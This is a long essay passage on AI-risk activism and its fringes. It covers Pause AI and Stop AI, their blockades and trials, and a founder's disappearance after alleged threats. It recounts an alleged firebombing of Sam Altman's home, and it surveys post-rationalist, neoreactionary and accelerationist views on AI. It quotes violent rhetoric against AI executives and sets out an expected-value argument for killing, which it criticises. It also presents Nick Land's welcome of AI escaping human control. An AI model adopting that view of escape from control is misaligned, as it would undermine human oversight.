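### A pause or a permanent ban

| | Pause AI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| When catastrophe could come | No date, but urgent | No official date; Kirchner spoke in 2024 of "a few years" |
| Chance of extinction | No figure of its own; quotes Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% within three decades | No figure; slogans such as "AI Will Kill Us All" |
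| Remedy | A pause in advanced AI so that safety measures can catch up | A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence |
| Breaking the law | Forbidden | Accepted, if nonviolent |
| Violence | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The groups also differ in mood. Pause AI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says that the organisation's members are "not so-called doomers" and that a pause is entirely achievable. Elmore can sound gloomier. In a 2024 documentary, she holds a sign saying that humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI.

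A pause makes sense to someone who thinks researchers could make superintelligence safe with more time. Kaufmyn doubts that anyone could guarantee its safety before building it. If he is right, a pause would only postpone the disaster. In a 2024 Stop AI press release, which WIRED later quoted, Kirchner said he would find "life not worth living" if AI replaced people in scientific discovery and took over their jobs. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might do both, so solving alignment wouldn't have satisfied him. MIRI falls somewhere between the two groups, because the halt it wants would end once researchers solved alignment.

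Stop AI has been less consistent about which systems are dangerous. It originally claimed on its website that any model trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations risked runaway self-improvement and doom. It later dropped this claim and proposed a permanent cap at 10²⁵, a hundred times higher, with life imprisonment for anyone who broke it. According to Techdirt, companies had trained dozens of models above the higher limit by late 2025. Humanity had not gone extinct, though a warning about a risk can be reasonable even if the worst doesn't happen. This is still a good reason to distrust the group's exact thresholds, especially as grounds for life imprisonment.

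### The split in 2024

Kirchner was already organising protests under the name No AGI when he began working with Pause AI US. The two groups held a joint demonstration outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices on 12 February 2024, under Pause AI's strict rules. Volunteers must sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers check the signs and may turn away one that shows blood, and someone is assigned to keep the pavement clear.

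Stop AI and Pause AI agree that they split over breaking the law, but they describe the split differently. Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Stop AI says it turned to an older tradition of sit-ins and deliberate arrest because Pause AI's approach was too mild for the danger. Kirchner said that Pause AI might look radical to people in technology but not to the general public, and that stopping the development of human-level AI altogether wasn't radical either.

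Kirchner's short timeline may have made arrest easier for him to accept. On a podcast in October 2024 he said that he and his colleagues didn't care about their criminal records "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". A conviction can make it harder to find work and housing for decades, which matters less to someone who doesn't expect to live that long. But a short timeline can't explain why all of them chose this kind of protest, because Reichstadter and Kaufmyn had practised civil disobedience for causes that didn't involve a belief that the world would end within a few years.

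### Blockades, a trial and hunger strikes

In September and October 2024, Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked the road outside OpenAI once and the company's entrance twice. The blockade with the longest legal aftermath came on 22 February 2025, when members of Stop AI chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on a public pavement a few feet away. They refused to move, and officers cut the chain.

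Stop AI hoped to use the courts to publicise its case. In November 2025 a public defender working for its members walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Sam Altman with a subpoena, in the hope that a jury would hear him answer questions about extinction. By then Reichstadter had also spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, though Anthropic carried on developing AI. Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* that Stop AI's organisers held hunger strikes outside several AI companies. One of Pause AI's objections to blockades was that they can trap other people inside a building, whereas the physical burden of a hunger strike falls on the striker.

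Accounts of the court cases conflict. Techdirt lists members going on trial in January 2025 and again that October, but Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* describes Kaufmyn as the first member to stand trial in the city, in 2026. Stop AI invited people to a press conference on 21 November 2025 where the defendants would speak "prior to their trial", so the October date was probably for an early stage of the proceedings.

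Kaufmyn's trial ended in June 2026 with the jury finding her guilty of four misdemeanours, as CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports. The judge later threw out, on free speech grounds, the count of interfering with a business. Her lawyers had argued necessity, meaning that she broke the law to prevent a much greater harm. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her about how hard it would be to guarantee that advanced AI was safe. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* quotes another researcher, David Krueger, as saying that Kaufmyn could go down in history as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk".

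The jury could have believed everything Russell said and still convicted her, because a chain on one company's door doesn't prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve only seven. She began on 14 August, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*. She must also stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

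Kaufmyn and her colleagues had begun demonstrating outside City Hall even before the court ordered her to keep away. She told Gazetteer SF that legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". Pause AI had been lobbying politicians all along, so in this respect Stop AI has moved back towards the group it left.

### Kirchner's disappearance

In late October 2025, Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to frighten people less and offer them more hope. Kirchner preferred a darker message. On 16 November, a planning meeting ended in an argument over the wording for a demonstration. According to Hall, Kirchner came to him that evening, demanded access to the group's money, and punched him several times in the head when he refused.

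Stop AI says that Kirchner accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. By the group's account, he had also renounced nonviolence, and Hall was afraid he might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says he told a friend at their last meeting that it was too late for nonviolence. The group kept him away from its money, expelled him and told the police about its fears.

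On Friday 21 November Kirchner was due in court over the February blockade. Before dawn he posted that he no longer belonged to Stop AI. He didn't come to court, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked, with his laptop and phone still there. They alerted the major AI companies. Shortly before 11 a.m. somebody called the police about a man threatening to hurt people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its staff to stay indoors and to take off their badges when they left.

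It isn't clear what Kirchner threatened to do. Callers told police that he had talked of going to several OpenAI offices to "murder people", and a police radio recording included a report that he might have bought weapons. But Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and as late as Thursday evening it hadn't believed he had a weapon. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff that there was no sign of "active threat activity". No threat in Kirchner's own words has become public. The alarm may have started with Stop AI's warnings and become more definite as people passed them on. The group was still right to give those warnings, since it had good reason to worry and couldn't find him.

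Kirchner hasn't given his side, so the account of the assault comes from people who had just fallen out with him. They still seem to have cared about him, and their public statement asked him to let them know he was okay. In December police warned that he could be armed and dangerous. In July 2026 he was still missing, with no reports that he had harmed anyone since he vanished.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

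At about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of the driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, a young man used a chair to try to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old community college student from Texas who worked part-time at a pizzeria.

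The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman. It says officers found him with kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning". It says the document argued for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, listed names and addresses, and included an admission of an attempt to kill Altman.

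Moreno-Gama's beliefs are well documented because he had been publishing essays for months. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes "A Eulogy for Man", in which he points out that advanced civilisations have often conquered weaker ones and asks why humans would knowingly create something more advanced than themselves. Writers on AI risk often make that comparison. Later in the essay, he praises "the Warrior", who is willing to kill as well as die for his ideas. Moreno-Gama also wrote that many technology leaders lacked strong morals, and cited Elon Musk's warnings about AI.

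He seems to have had little contact with the campaign groups. On Pause AI's public forum he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and in December 2025 he wrote there that "it's time to actually act". According to Pause AI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), its moderators found one of his messages ambiguous and warned him, but he didn't take part in any events or campaigns. The group banned him after the attack. A moderator also started deleting his messages, as the group usually does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. The Decoder first called him "likely a Pause AI follower" in a headline. It later changed the headline to say that fear of extinction had probably driven him, and added the group's denial that he was one of its activists.

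Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026) reports that Stop AI said on the day of the attack that, as far as it knew, nobody involved had ever been associated with it. Four days later, Stop AI said that Moreno-Gama had joined its public forum some months earlier, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" A moderator said yes, and he stopped posting. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that he also talked to a podcast's hosts about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive.

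Stop AI also said that it had removed both its founders in 2025 over provocative statements about violence. Reichstadter had written in September 2024 that if people treated the developers of human-level AI with precaution proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". He was saying what they deserved and didn't tell anyone to do it. But Stop AI was still advertising him as a speaker at its press conference in November 2025, more than a year later, though it had been much quicker to warn a stranger on its forum.

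Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, as well as federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. The most serious of them could mean life in prison, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* describes a bail hearing that month, where the prosecutor said Moreno-Gama had spent weeks planning the attack. His lawyer said he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The judge accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

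His lawyer has since said that he was acutely psychotic at the time and is now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but that the defence wasn't asking for it yet. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, the latest known date in the state case.

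Two days after the firebomb attack, police arrested two other people on suspicion of firing a gun from a car outside Altman's house. SFist's *Two Arrested In Shooting Near Sam Altman’s Home Following Separate Firebomb Attack* (2026) treats the shooting as a separate incident and mentions no connection with any campaign against AI.

### Does talk of extinction invite violence?

In December 2024, Weiss-Blatt asked whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", after the American who killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against technology. She makes much the same argument as The Dossier, that stakes this high can seem to justify almost anything, and adds that people who expect the apocalypse soon are under great stress. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young followers who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. The Philadelphia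 Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that several Silicon Valley figures made a similar argument after the attack on Altman's home, accusing AI's critics of inspiring political violence.

She deserves some credit for worrying about this before Kirchner disappeared. But two men are too few to show how large the effect is. Nobody knows how many frightened people heard the same slogans and only signed a petition, or what Kirchner and Moreno-Gama would have done without them. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, his illness may have mattered more than anything he read, though his reading could still have influenced whom he attacked.

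Like the protesters, Altman has expressed fear about AI, once saying that if people got it wrong, it could be "lights out for all of us". After the attack, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as doomers, but softened his criticism of Lehane after reading the full interview.

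Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of groups that campaign for a pause or for regulation. He told Goldman that the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy that movements often produce a radical fringe whose outbursts can make the moderates more credible. If that is true here, violence may do a movement less political damage than Yudkowsky expects. Moderates would also stand to gain from it, though Pause AI says that violence is morally wrong as well as harmful to its cause.

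Pause AI's main reply to Weiss-Blatt is that peaceful movements make violence less likely. It argues that without them, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly says that her group gives people "something other than violence to do".

This reply is hard to apply to Moreno-Gama, who had access to a peaceful movement for two years and hardly used it. Stop AI's rule against discussing violence was sensible, and a forum that allowed such discussion might have encouraged him. But the rule also seems to have ended his contact with people who might have argued him out of violence. The reply is even harder to apply to Kirchner, who had helped found a nonviolent group and had gone to court for it. Hall says Kirchner was exasperated by the movement's slow progress. Protest may calm frightened people less if they think they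 have only a few years and can see that it isn't working.

On the other hand, Kirchner's colleagues noticed the change in him, refused him money and called the police. Nobody is known to have done anything similar for Moreno-Gama, who allegedly planned his attack alone.

Campaigners could reduce the danger of violence without hiding what they believe. Pause AI can say that AI might kill everyone while banning signs and figures of speech that anyone could take for a threat. Stop AI went further, calling its blockades an attempt to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone". Most people think force is justified against a murderer if nothing else will stop him, so someone who takes the accusation literally will need a very good reason, not just a slogan, to stay peaceful.

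## What do post-rationalists, neoreactionaries and accelerationists expect from AI?

Post-rationalists mostly doubt that anyone can reason their way to a reliable forecast of AI. Nick Land, the neoreactionary who has written most about AI, thinks machine intelligence will escape human control and welcomes this. Effective accelerationists want powerful AI as soon as possible and consider attempts to slow it down more dangerous than the AI itself. Of the three groups, only the post-rationalists clearly grew out of the rationalist community, though they also borrowed a lot from writers outside it.

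### Post-rationalists and the limits of explicit reasoning

In *Postrationality an Oral History*, Gordon Worley, one of the founders, traces post-rationality to a house party in Berkeley around 2014 or 2015. He and two friends stayed up talking about Robert Kegan, a psychologist who thinks people's ways of understanding the world keep developing in adulthood. They started a reading group, partly because many of their friends had taken CFAR's training and still weren't achieving their goals. They read a tennis manual that was really about Zen, a book on improvised theatre, and *Meaningness*, a web-book by David Chapman. They came to think that working out how to live was the easy part and that their friends were failing to put it into practice.

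The Berkeley group fell apart as people moved on, but a larger scene formed on Twitter, where members often call it "This Part of Twitter". *Rational Magic* (2023), by Tara Isabella Burton in The New Atlantis, lists the scene's best-known essayists as Chapman and two writers for the blog Ribbonfarm, Venkatesh Rao and Sarah Perry. Burton also interviewed Tyler Alterman, the former Leverage recruit, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He used to judge possible friends by whether they would make good allies against existential risk. After years of depression and illness, he decided that friendship and creativity were necessities, and that rationalists were neglecting intuition, which he saw as a powerful way of finding things out.

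The post-rationalist scene never fully separated from LessWrong. *Explaining the Twitter Postrat Scene*, by a LessWrong member who enjoys both, describes it as unusually full of ordinary rationalists and suggests that people call themselves post-rationalists mainly to annoy other rationalists. One annoyed commenter called them "non-rationalists with funny hats", and another asked whether they were actually any happier. A third pointed out that Chapman has repeatedly said his work isn't a response to LessWrong, so the movement's most important writer on AI was probably never part of that community.

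Worley's main complaint is that the typical rationalist "is secretly a logical positivist", someone who hopes to build a complete and accurate description of the world from first principles. Rationalists usually deny this, but he thinks they act as if it were true. He also distinguishes the humility of putting a probability on a belief from the humility of doubting whether one understands the question.

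A p(doom) of 20% expresses only the first kind. It depends on words like "intelligence" and "goal" still describing the important facts about machines that nobody has built yet. If they don't, more careful arithmetic won't fix the estimate. Worley also likes a remark, which he thinks came from Anna Salamon, that people are good at judging the size of their effect on the world but bad at judging whether it is positive or negative. MIRI is a good example, since its founders set out to speed up the technology it now wants governments to ban.

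Rationalists often reply that if rationality means whatever works, then post-rationality is just more rationality. Worley accepts that the word can be defined that way, but says the definition doesn't describe how rationalists behave. A bigger problem for Worley's position is that companies must decide whether to build superintelligence, and governments whether to let them, before anyone knows whether it would kill everyone. A government that allows it is betting that the risk is tolerable, even if it never estimates that risk.

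Post-rationalists have no shared alternative to MIRI's forecast of AI, and they talk much more about meditation, therapy and friendship. Worley says that most of his days used to be a three or four out of ten and are now a nine, and he gives Buddhism much of the credit. His experience has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, though it may be a good reason to try Buddhism. Burton reports, as a kind of motto, Perry's view that it is better to be interesting and wrong than right and boring. That would also be a poor rule for deciding whether to build a superintelligence.

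### David Chapman's middle ground

Chapman did AI research at MIT before writing about meaning and Buddhism. His web-book *Better without AI* (2023) covers AI in more detail than anything else by writers whom post-rationalists claim as their own. He accepts that AI might end the world, but thinks it is more likely to destroy people's ability to make sense of the world, and with it their ability to act.

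Chapman complains that people who worry about AI have concentrated on two extremes. AI ethics deals with existing systems that treat individuals unfairly, such as software that discriminates against a minority, while AI safety deals with human extinction. He takes both seriously but is mostly interested in what lies between them, which he describes as disasters worse than the ordinary kind that kill "only a few million people" but less bad than extinction.

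The nearest of these dangers need no new technology. Chapman expects AI to make important decisions that nobody understands, so that companies follow strategies their managers can't explain and once-respected sources publish persuasive nonsense. In his main scenario, systems that choose and write what people see online learn that political anger holds attention, and they push people into ever more extreme activism until it ends in a world war. This doesn't require superintelligence or an AI with the goal of starting a war, only systems that are good at keeping people looking at a screen.

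Chapman considers the standard extinction story speculative. In his version, an AI rapidly improves itself, solves physics in seconds and releases deadly nanomachines. He agrees that nobody could stop such an AI, but thinks the story depends on several large leaps. This is a fair criticism of that story, but a weaker one of MIRI's general argument, which doesn't require nanomachines. AI has also become much more capable since he wrote, and systems that can carry out long projects and break into computer networks can be dangerous without solving physics in seconds.

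His recommendations are closer to MIRI's than his forecast is. He says people have come up with a few dozen reasonably plausible bad scenarios and no good ones, and that unless someone finds a specific path to a good outcome, "we should shut AI down". In the meantime, he wants stricter limits on collecting personal data and wants AI-generated content treated as a hazard to consumers, like a carcinogen in food.

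LessWrong readers received the book better than one might expect. One moved "fairly strongly" towards thinking that the war scenario was a real danger. Another liked the idea of borrowing from consumer protection, which has a record of success and needs people with different skills from those of alignment researchers. The same reader thought Chapman was too quick to dismiss alignment researchers' work as abstract. Others disputed the claim that there are no good scenarios. Another reader pointed out that most people already don't understand why governments and large organisations do what they do. This weakens the claim that incomprehensible decisions would be new, though people can at least question an official who made a bad decision.

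### Neoreaction and its LessWrong readers

Neoreaction began in 2007 with the blog of Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. Neoreactionaries think democracy was a mistake. They also think universities and the press, which Yarvin calls the Cathedral, decide what respectable people may believe. Yarvin would prefer a state run like a company, with one person in charge.

Yarvin commented on rationalist blogs in their early years. Burton explains in The New Atlantis that rationalists put up with the occasional neoreactionary, or even fascist, because they considered open debate essential to finding the truth. Neoreactionaries also shared the rationalists' taste for long essays and their contempt for conventional opinion.

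People still argue about how close rationalists and neoreactionaries were. *Reliable Sources the Story of David Gerard*, an essay that accuses a Wikipedia editor of trying to link the two groups in the public mind, maintains that they were distinct and didn't much like each other. A commenter who admired the essay thought it understated the connection. Both may be right. LessWrong's surveys found that most respondents were progressive and only a few per cent were neoreactionaries, but a few per cent of a large readership can write a lot of comments.

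The closest personal link between the rationalists and neoreaction is Michael Anissimov, who was a spokesman for MIRI when it was called the Singularity Institute. He left and became one of neoreaction's most active writers, arguing for monarchy and social hierarchy. In 2013 Scott Alexander published a long rebuttal of neoreaction, much of it directed at Anissimov's claims about how well kings had governed, and Anissimov replied. One commenter predicted that more and more rationalists would explore neoreaction once they got over how absurd it sounded. But Yudkowsky publicly denied that Anissimov's new blog had anything to do with LessWrong, and said that his community was on the side of the Enlightenment.

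We can learn little about AI from Anissimov's change of cause, since his case for monarchy didn't depend on any view of superintelligence. Neoreactionaries also disagree with each other about AI. In *There is no AI risk*, Yarvin argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. A person understands addition far better than a cat does, but a superintelligence wouldn't understand it much better than a person does. That is true of addition because people have already mastered it, but it wasn't true of Go, and it is much less obviously true of hacking, persuasion or biology.

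### Nick Land's welcome for machine intelligence

Land, a British philosopher, came to neoreaction from the academic left's theories of capitalism. e-flux, an art journal, calls him the key figure in the revival of interest in "acceleration" in the early 2000s. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the term "accelerationism" as a criticism of French thinkers of the 1970s who wanted to get beyond capitalism by pushing it further. Land dropped the hope that this would lead to something better for workers. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on his philosophy, traces how he came to see capital itself as an artificial intelligence alien to humanity. On that view, the takeover began long ago, so it makes little sense to ask when it will start.

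Land disagrees with rationalists about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The rational community's paperclip story relies on this thesis, because its AI is highly intelligent and its only final goal is to make paperclips. Both sides accept that nearly any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself, gather resources and become more capable. Rationalists call these instrumental goals because the AI pursues them to achieve something else.

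In a passage that the blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land writes that nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning that everything pursued for its own sake began as a means to something else. The craving for sugar in MIRI's comparison with evolution would be an example, since it began as a means of getting energy. Land concludes that an advanced AI would pursue intelligence itself, and would beat any rival still bound by its makers' purposes.

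Land defends this with a variation on one of Yudkowsky's examples. In Yudkowsky's version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks refusing it would be self-defeating, because Gandhi would be trusting something above intelligence as a guide to what is right.

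Rationalists have answered both arguments. One LessWrong commenter objected that Gandhi could look for a safer pill, or first try to work out what it would mean for his values to change for the better. Others said Land had missed the point about instrumental goals. An AI that wanted paperclips would make itself more intelligent in order to get more of them, so competition wouldn't weed it out. And if one AI came to control the world, it would have no competitors. Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, thinks both sides are wrong, because becoming more intelligent tends to change a mind's values but doesn't determine all of them.

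Even if Land were right about what a superintelligence would want, people wouldn't have to want it too. Evolution shaped humans to spread their genes, but nobody thinks couples who use contraception are making an error about biology. Pollack argues similarly that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose human health and happiness as his goal. Land calls such concerns "monkey business", but Pollack sees no reason to prefer a future in which humans "fall by the wayside".

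Many LessWrong users dismiss Land's posts as dark politics in obscure prose. One user argues that the community should engage with his thinking because some people building AI may share it without having read him. In this user's view, these people can't picture a good world after superintelligence, so they conclude that there is nothing to protect and keep building. The user therefore considers it more useful to describe a future they might want to live in than to warn them about extinction.

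### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 as a response to effective altruists and to the people its followers call "doomers". The name plays on "effective altruism". Its main founder was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and who posted pseudonymously as Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023. He wrote some of the movement's first statements with another pseudonymous user, bayeslord. The movement overlapped with the post-rationalists on Twitter, and some of its followers had been rationalists or effective altruists. But most of its support came from programmers, founders and investors who had never belonged to either community, so it is mainly a counter-movement and only partly an offshoot.

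Verdon's argument starts from the physicist Jeremy England's thermodynamic theory of how life began. When a small system exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature, a process that gives off heat Q is more likely than its exact reversal by a factor of e^(Q/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If Q is ten times kT, the factor is about 22,000, so changes that give off a lot of heat are very unlikely to reverse. England suggested that matter driven by an outside source of energy, such as sunlight, may therefore tend to settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy well, and that living things are an example.

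Verdon extends this to civilisation. Bacteria use more free energy than rocks, cities use more than bacteria, and a civilisation with superintelligent machines could use far more than either. He speaks of following the "will of the universe" towards larger and more intelligent civilisations, and measures progress partly by how much energy they use. According to its founding statements, the movement has no special loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

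The physics gives this little support. The formula compares a process with its own reversal, and doesn't show that the universe favours a civilisation over another way of giving off heat, such as a forest fire. Even if the universe did tend towards civilisation, that wouldn't make civilisation good. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that one can't derive what ought to happen from what does happen alone, and people resist physical tendencies whenever they repair a roof or take medicine. Energy use is also an odd measure of success for anyone who cares about people, because a planet covered in paperclip factories would score highly on it.

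An accelerationist could make the more modest claim that societies which grow will outlast those which don't, so a society that chooses not to grow is choosing to disappear. This is plausible as a prediction, and it gives people who want their society to survive a reason to value growth. But it gives them an equally good reason to avoid extinction, so it can't settle whether a particular technology is too dangerous to build.

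The accelerationists' argument from markets is stronger. They say nobody knows enough to plan the development of a new technology, but thousands of competing companies can try things, copy what works and drop what doesn't. They also fear that safety rules would leave AI in the hands of a few companies and governments, which could then use it to control everyone else. They would prefer many competing AIs, with published designs, to keep one another in check.

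MIRI's proposals give this fear some basis, because an authority able to track the world's advanced chips and shut down any forbidden project would have a great deal of power, which someone might abuse. But trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and MIRI argues that they would not survive this one. Competition among superintelligences also might not help humans, just as competition among farmers does not help chickens.

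In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which honours Beff Jezos and Nick Land as "patron saints". Andreessen argues that AI will save lives and that slowing it down will therefore cause deaths, which he calls a form of murder. Stop AI makes the opposite accusation, that OpenAI is attempting to murder everyone. Andreessen's argument is reasonable if the risk of extinction is tiny, but if the risk is 10%, a delay that removed most of it would be worth postponing a great many cures.

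### Expecting superintelligence without expecting catastrophe

Former insiders such as Taylor disputed the community's timelines, but an accelerationist could accept every date in *AI 2027* up to the arrival of superintelligence and still look forward to it, expecting cheap energy, new medicines and machines that people can control or at least trade with. This is a disagreement about facts, because the accelerationist would be wrong if the machines turned out to be uncontrollable.

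Land disagrees with MIRI in another way, about whether the outcome would be bad. Both think that a superintelligence would escape human control and follow its own purposes, and that humans might well not survive. MIRI calls this the worst thing that could happen, while Land regards it as intelligence developing beyond humans. Neither better forecasting nor safety research can resolve that dispute, since he would be disappointed by an AI that stayed obedient to humans.

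## Did belief in imminent catastrophe cause the harm?

Fear of an approaching AI catastrophe probably made a few people more dangerous, but it explains only part of the harm these groups did. Leverage Research and Black Lotus hurt people, but no one has reported that either group made forecasts about AI. Thousands of rationalists expect a catastrophe and have hurt nobody. Fear works best as an explanation for Sam Kirchner, who thought he might have only a few years to live. In other groups, the belief that a handful of people had to save the world seems to have mattered more, along with isolation, exhaustion and leaders whom nobody could contradict.

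### What former members blame

Brennan interviewed ten people associated with the troubled groups, as well as others who remembered the community's early days. Some were Brennan's exes or former clients, and one was the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties may have made people more willing to talk openly, but they may also have made Brennan slower to doubt what they said.

Academics who study abusive groups often treat the groups' beliefs as excuses and attribute the harm to threats, lost sleep, isolation and manipulation. Most of Brennan's interviewees stressed that this wasn't true for them. They agreed that isolation had made things worse, but thought the beliefs were the main problem.

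They may be right, but they are also the people most likely to hold this view, because rationalists pride themselves on acting on arguments. Someone looking back on a few terrible years might also find it easier to blame an idea than a person who bullied them.

The beliefs the interviewees blamed were mostly not about AI. At Leverage the trouble came from a theory of the mind and later from a belief in "demons", and in Black Lotus it came from Dill's teaching that everyone is selfish and lying. For the Zizians, Brennan blames the rule against giving in to threats. A person could believe any of these things while thinking superintelligence is impossible. The interviews are therefore decent evidence that ideas did harm, but much weaker evidence that ideas about AI did.

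Scholars of terrorism have a similar debate. Terrorists usually give ideological reasons for what they do, as the introduction to Holbrook's *Sacred violence* points out, but some researchers put more weight on economics or mental health. *Terrorism and Ideology* (Holbrook and Horgan, 2019) tries to reconcile the two sides by looking less at doctrine and more at the identity it gives people. This approach fits the Zizians fairly well. LaSota used her theory of two cores to tell readers which few people were good, and a reader who badly wanted to be one of them might not have looked closely at its claims about the brain.

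### How beliefs about AI could do harm

The most obvious danger is that enormous stakes make ordinary limits seem unimportant. One interviewee told Brennan that "something, something dead babies" justifies an awful lot, and human extinction would justify more. If killing one person lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average in a world of eight billion people. Nobody can measure so small a change, so whoever does the calculation can choose a figure that gives the answer they wanted.

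Daniel Moreno-Gama may have reasoned this way, if prosecutors are right about the attack on Sam Altman's home. Kirchner's colleagues feared that he had begun to do the same. Black Lotus made a similar calculation about Dill's depression rather than AI. The Zizians fit this pattern less well than they seem to. LaSota thought the fate of every sentient being was at stake, but her associates are accused of killing a landlord, a Border Patrol agent and the parents of one of the accused. A forecast about superintelligence gives no reason to kill any of them, unless one assumes that whatever protects the group protects the world.

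Believing that the stakes are high also makes people feel important. Brennan found that the Zizians and the researchers at Leverage both felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived. An interviewee who knew the Zizians said this makes small things seem very big, so that a gunfight with the police comes to feel like the same kind of event as an argument about the dishes. The Leverage researchers felt this important without a theory about AI. In Black Lotus, only Dill was supposed to be extraordinary, and the others were there to help him.

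A sense of grandeur can also do people good. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. His belief was about as grand as anyone's at Leverage. Brennan thinks the difference was that his housemates helped him turn it into ordinary skills.

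Another explanation is despair. Someone who expects extinction soon may see no point in becoming a nurse or a novelist, but few people have the skills to do AI safety research. By Brennan's account, some are repeatedly rejected or move from one badly run nonprofit to another, and the less fortunate join a group that promises to fix whatever is holding them back. They will put up with a great deal of "debugging" if they think their trauma or attention disorder is stopping them from preventing the end of the world. This explanation depends on short timelines more than the others do, since someone with thirty years could retrain. It fits Kirchner, who had tried protest and thought it too slow, but not Leverage, whose members were wildly hopeful, or LaSota, who hated talk of a doomed last stand.

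Finally, anyone who thinks the world's governments and companies are blundering towards extinction has a reason to distrust experts in general. Jessica Taylor told Brennan that rationalists see society building self-improving AI, conclude that they should work everything out for themselves, and then find that some of them aren't clever enough to do it well. Leverage and the Zizians both dismissed outside opinion, although Leverage's objection was to academic psychology. Stop AI mostly didn't dismiss it, and recruited climate protesters, called a Berkeley professor as a witness and rang the police when it was worried about Kirchner.

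### Isolation, poverty and illness

When Brennan asked how people could tell that their project wasn't a cult, one interviewee answered, "You leave the house regularly." Leverage's researchers lived together, mostly dated each other, and relied on the organisation for meals and transport, and even to handle their post. Some were helpless when they left. Several people told Brennan that the main sign of someone becoming a Zizian was disappearing from the internet for a few months and then appearing in a news story about a murder.

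Isolation makes any belief harder to correct, so it is a good explanation of why these groups went further than other rationalists with similar ideas. But belief can itself cause isolation. People who regard meat eaters as monsters will lose most of their friends even if no one tells them to cut ties. New Humanist suggests that strict veganism isolated the Zizians in this way, and that poverty then pushed them to live in boats and trailers, where they saw mainly each other.

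Many people in these groups were also poor, traumatised or mentally ill. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of several such groups, told Brennan that two people can have very different experiences of the same organisation, depending on whether they felt secure enough to object or leave. That would help explain why former members of Leverage disagree so much. It explains less about Ophelia Bauckholt, who gave up a job at a trading firm.

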